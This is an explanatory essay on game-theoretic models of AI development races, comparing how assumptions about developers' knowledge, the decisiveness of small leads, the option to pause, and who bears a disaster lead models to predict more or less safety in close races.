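# Which assumptions decide whether AI race models predict less or more safety

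## The basic race model and its prediction that a close race is less safe

An AI race model is a game-theoretic model in which several developers each want to be first with a powerful and risky technology, and each can go faster by taking less care. Researchers use these models to work out how much care self-interested developers will take, and what would lead them to take more. Some models predict that developers in a close race will cut safety to almost nothing, while others predict that developers will grow more careful as the gap between them closes. The predictions differ because the models make different assumptions, which are easiest to see by starting from the simplest model.

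The question became practical in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to admit outside evaluators first, then coordinate within democracies, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. By that evening Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

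The standing objection to slowing AI development is that a rival would press ahead. The former Trump official David Sacks, whom Berkowitz quotes, is among those who have raised it about China. Amodei partly accepts it, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. The same worry applies to competition between companies. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists domestic competition and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it doesn't limit how fast they develop. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposed a pause but wanted legal speed limits.

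Whether the objection is right depends on how rivals respond to each other, which is what race models are meant to describe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) grant that each firm may expect its rival to press ahead, but add that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain each other.

### What a race model has to specify

Anyone who builds a race model has to answer six questions. Who are the players, and how many are there? Do they choose a level of caution once, or a speed they can change from day to day? What is the prize for winning, and how much does a loser still get? What determines the winner, and does luck play a part? Who suffers if the winner's system causes a disaster? What do the players know about their own strength and their rivals'? Two models can both describe reckless competition and still make opposite predictions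 about safety because they differ on one of these assumptions.

People use "racing is dangerous" to mean several comparisons, so it also matters which one a result is about. One compares a close race with a race that has a clear leader, and the models conflict on this one. Another compares racing with coordination. In an illustrative calculation by Gan, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to single digits. That result doesn't show whether a close race is worse than one with a clear leader, since both could be far worse than coordination.

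A developer's safety level is the chance, from 0 to 1, that its system works without causing a disaster. Disaster risk is the probability that the race as a whole ends in one. In one version of Gan's model, each lab adds a fixed hazard of its own, so total risk rises as more labs join, even if each does less risky research.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

Most later work builds on or disputes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Its entire game can be described in one paragraph.

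In the basic model, n developers race to build an AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Once someone has won, the other developers' safety levels don't matter, because their systems are never used.

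A developer gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is the enmity between developers, meaning how much a developer loses when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 a developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If the winner's AI succeeds with probability s, the expected payoff is s for the winner and (1 − e)s for every other developer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that giving every developer 0 after a disaster assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally.

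The maximum capability μ determines how much skill and resources matter to winning the race, relative to cutting corners. Going from full safety to none always adds exactly 1 to a developer's score. If μ is 0.5, a developer that drops all precautions beats any fully careful rival, however capable, but if μ is 10, dropping them seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own. They suggest that real developers might get there if each trims its safety a little, sees the others do the same, and trims again.

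### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the model's prediction depends on when the second strongest developer (the laggard) would gain by undercutting the strongest (the leader) on safety. The gap in capability between them is Δ.

Suppose the leader settles on safety s. The laggard starts Δ behind, so to overtake it must choose a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, because that is the chance its hurried system works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting therefore pays only if

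s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times in four. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3, compared with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from losing. When the leader chooses 0.25, the laggard would have to go below 0.05 to win, which is no better than the 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 it gets by losing. The leader's safety rises to 0.75 with a lead of 0.6 and is complete with a lead of 0.8 or more.

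The basic model predicts that a closer race is less safe. When the two developers are tied, Δ is zero, and safety is also zero at any enmity above zero. Disaster is then certain even if each developer would barely mind losing to the other, because at any positive safety level one of them can win the race by cutting safety slightly.

At e = 1, safety equals Δ, which matches Amodei's remark that a leader can slow down only by the size of its lead. At lower enmity, the leader can slow down by a bit more than its lead. In the example above, a lead of 0.2 allows safety of 0.25, because the laggard would rather let a fairly risky rival win than win itself when disaster is almost certain. Fear of disaster therefore provides some restraint, but very little when the gap is small.

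When e is below 1, the model also has equilibria in which the laggard sets its safety so low that it would regret winning, and the leader has to cut its own safety further to stay ahead. Δ/e is the most safety the leader can keep, so the model's already low estimates of safety in close races are the most optimistic its rules allow.

### What developers know and how many there are

The lead has this effect only when developers can see it. Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which developers can't see the lead and so don't react to its size.

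In the first case, developers do not know their own capability. "Racing to the Precipice" described this in 2013 as close to the truth, because research groups knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Everyone then picks the same safety level, s, and wins with probability 1/n. A tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth es, the difference between winning and watching a rival succeed. The expected loss from the cut is ε/n, because lower safety hurts a developer only when it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More developers make the race less safe here because the gain from a cut does not depend on n, while the loss shrinks as n grows.

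In the other case, each developer knows only its own capability. A developer with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak developers take more risk than strong ones because a small cut in safety raises their small chance of winning by a large proportion.

The disaster risk of the race is the average risk over all possible random draws of capabilities. The percentages below are for e = 1 and μ = 2.

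| What developers know | Disaster risk | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en−e+1)) if μ < en−e+1; otherwise (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ) | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) | 42% | 67% |

The percentages describe an invented population of developers and are not forecasts. The 0% is also sensitive to μ, because it sits right at the point where full safety becomes worthwhile. At μ = 1.5 it would be 25%. Whether the percentages rise or fall is more informative than their exact values.

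Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With two developers who know each other's capabilities, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts it from 42% to 23%. Doubling μ has the same effect, because only the ratio of e to μ matters in that setting. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about μ, which the technology largely determines, though funders could favour approaches where risk-taking brings little return. They see more scope for lowering enmity, through trust between groups, shared discoveries and joint projects. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers could commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profit, which would make losing less bad and so have the same effect as lowering enmity.

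Adding developers raises the risk both when they know nobody's capability and when they know everyone's. When all capabilities are public, more developers raise the risk only by shrinking the leader's average lead. The average gap between the best and second-best of n developers is μ/(n + 1), so at μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two developers to 0.33 with five.

The exception arises when developers know only their own capability and μ is high. With enmity e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the disaster risk is 3.0% with two developers and only 1.3% with five, even though developers below the threshold for full precautions are less careful when they have more rivals. That threshold is a capability of 1.5 with two developers and 3 with five, so a developer with capability 1.2 would choose safety of 0.8 against one rival and 0.4 against four. But a disaster requires the winner to be below the threshold, which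 happens only if every developer is below it. The probability of that is 0.3², or 9%, for two developers and 0.6⁵, or about 7.8%, for five. In those cases, the best of five also tends to be closer to the threshold than the best of two, so the average risk is one third with two developers and one sixth with five. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 3.0% and 1.3%. At μ = 1, with enmity still 0.5, adding developers raises the risk, from 56% with two to 72% with five.

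Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when developers know nobody's capability, not even their own. The paper calls the added danger from knowing more "the curse of too much information". When capability matters a lot (high μ), developers who know only their own capability also face less risk than developers who know everyone's. With two developers, enmity e = 1 and μ = 4, the risk is 8% with private knowledge and 23% with public knowledge. This is because private knowledge is dangerous only when all developers turn out weak, while public knowledge is dangerous whenever the top two turn out close, which is much more common. When enmity and μ are both low, however, public knowledge is safer than private. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two developers face a risk of 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private, so more information doesn't always add risk once developers know their own capability.

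### What the model leaves out

The basic model assigns capabilities at random, but the lab with the highest score then wins for certain, however thin the margin. The collapse of safety in a dead heat depends on this assumption. Gan instead uses a contest in which arriving earlier improves a lab's odds without guaranteeing a win. The amount of safety these models predict depends heavily on how surely a small advantage wins, which some authors call decisiveness.

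The model also leaves out time. Developers choose their level of safety once, their scores are determined, and the AI is built. Amodei argues for slowing down because another year or two before models reach critical capabilities would let researchers make progress on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The model excludes this benefit because safety only reduces speed and nobody learns anything by waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states hold a technology back while they learn to make it less dangerous. They find conditions under which the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up, the opposite of the prediction above.

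In the basic model, each developer moves only once, so none can see another stop and respond by stopping too. This is probably the model's most serious gap as support for the objection that a rival would press ahead. Armstrong and colleagues mention a step-by-step version of the race as a possible refinement but don't develop it. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms pause, watch each other and start again, and in their model racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium if the danger is high enough.

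## Models in which a close race is safer than a lopsided one

In the basic model, the leader can keep a safety level of at most Δ/e, so two tied developers have no safety at all. In two later models, a close race is safer than a lopsided one under some conditions. Stafford and colleagues attribute the danger of a lopsided race to a laggard that could still win by taking a reckless chance, while Fudenberg and Koh attribute it to a leader with too much to lose by waiting.

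### A laggard that gambles

Stafford and colleagues model two countries that each want to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each country's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period it either waits or deploys, and at the end it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A country that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one. Choosing the more powerful version improves a country's odds of winning but raises the risk of disaster, because the country understands that version less well. At level 3 a country has mastered the technology and can win with no risk.

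Both countries get a payoff of −1 from a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the level of enmity. Because e is always below 1, each country would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. The key comparison is between a gap, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and a tie at level 2.

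A simplified version of the laggard's choice shows why a gap can be worse. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys, its attempt ends the race with probability p, which includes the probability d of a disaster. Waiting costs it e. Deploying costs it d + (1 − p)e on average, since it still loses whenever the attempt fails harmlessly. It therefore gambles if

e × p > d.

Take d = 0.11, a value from one of the paper's numerical examples, and p = 0.14. At e = 0.9 the left side is 0.126, so the laggard gambles, even though its attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. At e = 0.5 the left side is 0.07, so it waits.

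If the laggard catches up, at level 2 it can build an equally powerful version that it understands better, with a disaster risk of only 0.01. The attempt still ends the race 14% of the time, but now with a 13% chance of a win and a 1% chance of disaster. The country also has less reason to deploy early, because a tied country that waits until someone masters the technology has an even chance of winning. Deploying early saves it only half as much, so it takes the risk if e × p/2 > 0.01. With p = 0.14, that holds when e is above about 0.14.

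| Enmity | Laggard while behind | Both countries once tied | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Wait | Neither |
| 0.5 | Waits | Deploy the safer version | The tie |
| 0.9 | Gambles | Deploy the safer version | The gap |

The paper's Proposition 2 shows the same pattern in the full model, where the laggard may also catch up by waiting and the leader makes its own choices. If e × p is at most twice the risk of the safer version, nobody deploys early and there is no disaster risk. Above that level, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, but once e × p passes a second threshold, the gap is more dangerous. A tie is therefore safer only when enmity and the laggard's chance of success with weaker technology are both high. If either is too low, the laggard stays out however high the other is.

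The proposition also requires that the safer version has a low risk, that the riskier one has an intermediate risk, and that knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Stafford and colleagues report similar patterns for many other values, and in a version where even the highest level of knowledge leaves some risk. Their results describe the equilibrium with the least disaster risk, so rivals who fail to coordinate on it could face a higher risk. The rule Δ/e is also a best case, so the two models are fairly comparable on this point.

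The most important difference between the basic model and that of Stafford and colleagues is how a race ends. In the basic model, the country with the slightest edge is certain to win, whereas in the model of Stafford and colleagues a country's chance of finishing does not depend on its position relative to its rival. A rival that deploys a more powerful version gets the first try, but if that try fails harmlessly, the more careful country still has its own chance to win. Because taking more risk gives a country an advantage but does not guarantee that it wins, two tied countries have no reason to keep undercutting each other's safety until it reaches zero.

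Catching up also gives the laggard safer technology. Proposition 2 therefore applies when the gap closes because the laggard learns more, not when it closes because somebody holds the leader back.

The model also does not imply that close races are generally safer than lopsided ones. Disaster risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it has little hope of winning even if it cuts corners. As the laggard improves, it first becomes more reckless, and it may become careful again only when it draws level. When the laggard has partly caught up, the leader can add to the danger by deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

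In a situation like that, outsiders could reduce the risk by helping either the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice and suggest that lowering enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk, whereas most other changes, including making the technology safer, can raise or lower it.

A laggard that is close behind also has more to bargain with. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model in which a leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research. The model is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power in return for a promise not to build weapons. When both the prize for winning and the benefits of smaller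 advances are high, the countries avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader into a deal.

Sharing knowledge can sustain a deal when payments cannot. The laggard knows from the start that a leader who gets far enough ahead will have no reason to keep paying. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. But a very small gap can also rule out a deal, and when smaller advances are worth little, a leader can sometimes persuade a distant laggard not to compete at all. Here too, an intermediate gap is sometimes best.

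### A leader that waits for its rival

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. A firm that stops can start again, unlike in the same pair's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). Safety research raises a threshold at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster at a rate that can rise with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

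In this model, only the leader's capability creates danger. However fast a laggard races, it adds no risk until it reaches the front, so the safety of the race depends on the leader's behaviour.

The leader can hold back in a pattern Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. It slows to the speed of safety research if it is on the threshold, and may stop altogether if it is somewhat above it. The laggard keeps racing until it catches up, and then the two firms move forward together, no faster than safety research allows. The leader gives up its lead because a safe future with an equal rival can be worth more to it than a dangerous future in which it is ahead.

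Whether this works depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from going faster. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α > β. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would give an all-out race from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. This effective hazard produces three regions.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
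|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The lower border is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both keeping to the speed of safety research. If the hazard is smaller than that, both do better if both race. The upper border applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. Slowing down wouldn't slow the rival, so the leader would give up the full return on its own capability, and the hazard has to be larger before slowing down alone is worthwhile. In the top region, the theorem rules out both firms racing in every situation, but it doesn't show that every remaining equilibrium is safe.

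In the middle region, the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other, so the objection that a rival would press ahead can be self-fulfilling. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3. The borders are then 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For two firms tied on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit and racing forever 0.345, so both would gain about 16% from pacing. But a leader that expects its rival to race regardless gets 0.345 if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down until its small lead has gone and then resumes racing.

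Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing possible in more cases and all-out racing in fewer. If the hazard is a constant 0.3 above the threshold, and α and β are the same as before, only racing is an equilibrium when g is 0.5. When g is 0.9, the borders fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a hazard of 0.3 is in the top region, because racing is now only slightly faster than pacing. Patience has this effect when the hazard grows with distance, since patient firms give more weight to the dangers late in a race.

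A wider lead never makes the leader more willing to pause, and in some positions it makes a leader race when it would otherwise have paused, because waiting for the rival takes longer and sacrifices a larger advantage. In the basic model, by contrast, a wide lead allows the leader to be careful. A leader that is overtaken in that model loses the whole race, whereas here a firm that lets its rival draw level keeps earning profits. In the top region, however, a leader exactly on the threshold holds back no matter how far ahead it is.

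Pacing also works only if it starts early enough. If the leader is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety research would expose it to danger for a long time and reduce its growth too much, so the firms keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium.

These results assume that each firm can see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between developing a model internally and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that secretly speeds up can use the lag to build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing fails whatever the lag when the effective hazard is below the lower border, and can survive any lag when the hazard is at or above the upper border. In between, if the hazard also never exceeds the upper border, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag.

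With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers in the example above, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. A firm that cheated for that long would be 0.3 units ahead when its rival found out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models, because this would shorten the lag.

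### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people who fall behind take more risks. Online participants played in pairs as rival companies. In every round, each chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

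Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. Players could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk.

The main analysis, which covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs, did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task also did not predict how they played. A group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

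The findings about falling behind come from exploratory analyses run after these hypotheses had failed. In the fullest regression, when a player chose Safe in the previous round, an Unsafe move by the opponent in that round raises the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Being a step further ahead lowers those odds by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048).

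The result for position is fragile. Without a control for the player's first move, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113). The pattern reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position also partly results from earlier recklessness, since Unsafe moves put a player in front. The word "Drives" in the paper's title is therefore too strong.

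The effect of the opponent's last move is more robust than that of position. It is significant in every version of the main regression that includes it, with coefficients from 0.607 to 0.863. But in the preregistered type of model, both effects fall just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.057 for the opponent's last move and 0.064 for position).

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83% across the models. The models also differed in how they responded to their position and their opponent, sometimes in the opposite direction from people. In a separate test, another, smaller model recalled the rules almost perfectly but often lost track of the state of the race, so a model's moves may not reflect an understanding of the game.

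The experiment can test predictions about how individual players respond to each other. It weakly supports the idea that players who are behind take more risks, and better supports the idea that one player's recklessness makes others more reckless. The second idea matters for pacing, which depends on rivals reacting to what they see.

It also tests the evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built to interpret their results, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Pham and colleagues report that, in its main setting, the model predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at a maximum risk of 90%. People showed no such drop, and the model matches them only when behaviour in it is much more random.

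The experiment can't show whether a close race has a lower disaster risk than a lopsided one. Every pair started level under the same competitive rules, so the researchers never compared close races with races that had a clear leader from the start. Players also had no option to wait while the technology became safer, so the experiment couldn't test Fudenberg and Koh's pause.

Players also could not cause a disaster that harmed their opponent. The experiment could still test whether laggards gamble if this alone were the problem, because Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the country that causes it. But in their model a laggard that gambles can suffer a disaster while it is still behind, whereas a player who finished behind in the experiment kept all their earnings however recklessly they had played. The rules themselves therefore gave laggards a reason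 to take risks.

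## The prize, the number of developers and who bears the disaster

In most race models, a disaster ruins the losers of the race as well as the winner. A worse disaster makes developers more careful only if holding back makes the disaster less likely. If a rival would go ahead with an equally dangerous system, a developer that holds back gives up the prize and faces the same risk of disaster.

### A rival that deploys anyway

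Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works this out for two players who can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task a person can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability s its system is safe and it collects a prize V. Otherwise both players lose D. If the loser gets no part of the prize, the payoffs are

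deploying first: sV − (1 − s)D − I

being beaten: −(1 − s)D

A player deploys when the first line is larger than the second. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − s)D, appears in both lines and cancels, so the condition is V > I/s and the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

Suppose I is 1, s is 0.5 and D is 10. Either player will deploy once the prize exceeds 2, although deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 12, and the two players together gain only when it exceeds 22. At a prize of 5, a player will deploy because deploying first has an expected payoff of −3.5, while being beaten has an expected payoff of −5. If D rises to 100, the players still deploy once the prize exceeds 2, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 102. Tan calls the range between the prize at which players deploy and the prize at which the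 deployer expects to gain the "suicide region". It grows as D rises.

If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −3.5 or −5. Tan leaves this outcome out of the comparison because the model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will deploy. In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds back can expect peace. Its payoff from waiting is 0, so the disaster no longer cancels out when the state compares striking with waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

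The disaster also matters if a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, but then greater fear of a disaster speeds up the race by making the player deploy sooner. Suppose a player puts the chance that its own system would be safe at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45. By deploying first, it avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so it now deploys at a prize of 1 instead of 2.

One of Tan's two proposed remedies is a penalty that only the deploying player pays, so it doesn't cancel out. The penalty has to be 2D, or 20 in the example, to delay deployment until the two players together would gain from it. Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so real penalties would only narrow the suicide region. Nobody could collect a penalty after an extinction either, so developers would pay a deposit in advance and forfeit it if they deployed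 without a safety certificate. The 2D figure assumes that the penalty is charged only when the system turns out unsafe, so it doesn't apply exactly to such a deposit.

The other remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a fraction k of it, players deploy at I/((1 − 2k)s). In the example, giving the loser about 45% raises this value from 2 to 22, and with an equal split neither player has any reason to go first.

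### A pause that removes some of the risk

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that a disaster hits both sides, yet they conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it causes a disaster. A pausing state is less likely to win, but if it does, its system is always safe.

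A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both states C. The winner's advantage W plays the role of enmity. The expected payoff of a state with safety level s, facing a rival with safety level s′, is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C].

A state that pauses removes the risk in the cases where it wins, so C does not cancel. How much this helps depends on whether the rival also pauses. With two equally capable states and little luck (σ = 0.1, where σ is the technological uncertainty), the disaster risk is 15% if both race. If one pauses, it still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the risk to 12.3%. If the other pauses too, the risk falls to zero. Joining a rival's pause therefore removes more than four times as much risk as pausing alone.

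The model accordingly has two conditions for pausing:

if the rival pauses: C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))q − 1

if the rival races: C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B = 0.15/σ measures how much racing improves a state's odds. For equally capable states, q is 0.5 and the conditions give these values.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Lowest C for pausing if the rival pauses | Lowest C for pausing if the rival races |
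|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they think the harm from a disaster would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Both pause if they think it would be more than 8.9 times that value. In between, each state wants to do what the other does, much as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger part.

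As σ approaches zero, the value in the last column grows without limit, because a pausing state can no longer beat a racing one. This is Tan's situation, in which restraint only shifts the risk to the rival. The value for joining a rival's pause stays finite, at 2.3 when W is 1. So the two papers disagree because Tan rules out both a careful winner and a rival that also waits.

A higher risk doesn't always favour a pause. If the risk from racing rises from 15% to 30%, the values in the first row change from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.6 and 21. In this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose.

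The lead also matters in two ways. If one state is 0.1 ahead and the other numbers are the same as in the first row, a joint pause is possible only when C is at least 2.8, because the laggard has more to gain from racing. But when C is 4.3 or more, a joint pause is the only equilibrium, since the leader pauses whatever the laggard does and the laggard then joins it. With a lead of 0.2 and C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

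These results depend on a pause being perfectly safe and on the race ending when one state wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence, in which case a careful winner would not have removed the danger.

The two models also differ on the effect of a smaller accident. Tan expects such a "warning shot" to change little unless it leads to liability or prize-sharing, whereas in the model of Roussel and colleagues it can make a state pause instead of race if it raises the state's estimate of C. As evidence, Tan observes that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government AI safety institutes as signs that estimates of C are rising. Tan's observation fits both models, because states whose estimate of C is still too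 low would keep racing in either. The letters and polls show that more people are worried, but not that any government's estimate of C is near the level at which it would pause.

A firm's restraint can reduce risk by making its rival stop, even when it removes no risk directly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms stop for good and that the danger continues until both have stopped. Once the risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the first to stop knows that the second will follow, because the second would rather keep its existing profits than go on alone. So neither firm goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at its current level. In Tan's model, the first deployment ends the game, so firms never respond to a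 rival's restraint.

### A disaster that hits only the reckless developer

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To regulate or not*, start from the opposite assumption, that a disaster wipes out the earnings of the unsafe developer alone. An unsafe developer is v times as fast as a safe one but suffers a disaster with probability p. The developers copy whatever strategy earns more. In a short race, where the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way, two conditions matter:

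developers earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe: p > 1 − 1/v

safe behaviour tends to spread: p > 1 − 1/(3v)

The 3 is the ratio of the payoff from unsafe play to the payoff from safe play, before accounting for speed and disasters. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which adds up to 1.5 prizes. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, which adds up to 0.5.

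If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two conditions require risks of 33% and 78%. Between those values, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but they tend to become unsafe anyway. Above 78%, fear of their own losses is enough to make them act safely. A large enough private risk can therefore keep developers from becoming unsafe, which Tan's shared disaster can't do, though 78% is a very high risk.

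Han and colleagues also let a disaster destroy the safe rival's earnings. In a short race this makes almost no difference, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has few other earnings. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the prize, it makes developers less careful, because being careful no longer protects them from the damage. With one set of the paper's values and no chance of being caught, a strategy of staying safe until the rival is unsafe can compete with constant unsafe play at risks above 25% if a disaster harms only the unsafe developer, but the risk must exceed 50% if the safe rival fully shares the harm. Han and colleagues count the extra risk-taking between those thresholds as an improvement because developers earn more on average from unsafe play there, but their measure of welfare leaves out everyone outside the race.

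*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies an intermediate case where a firm that deploys an unsafe system pays for part of the harm. Deploying early brings a larger market share. At a moderate risk, competing firms may deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profit. At a higher risk, they may wait too long, each hoping that the other will test the technology on the public first. When the risk is high enough, neither deploys early, whether they compete or not. Liability makes these delays possible because the deploying firm bears a cost that its rival doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh similarly expect pacing to be easier to sustain if firms take any of society's losses into account.

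### More developers

In the basic model, adding developers usually raises the disaster risk. In the short race of Han and colleagues, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk is at least 78% with two developers, or 94% with five. The required risk rises because a single unsafe developer is enough to deprive all the safe ones of the prize.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives another reason, using a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists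 work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, which matches Tan's cancellation.

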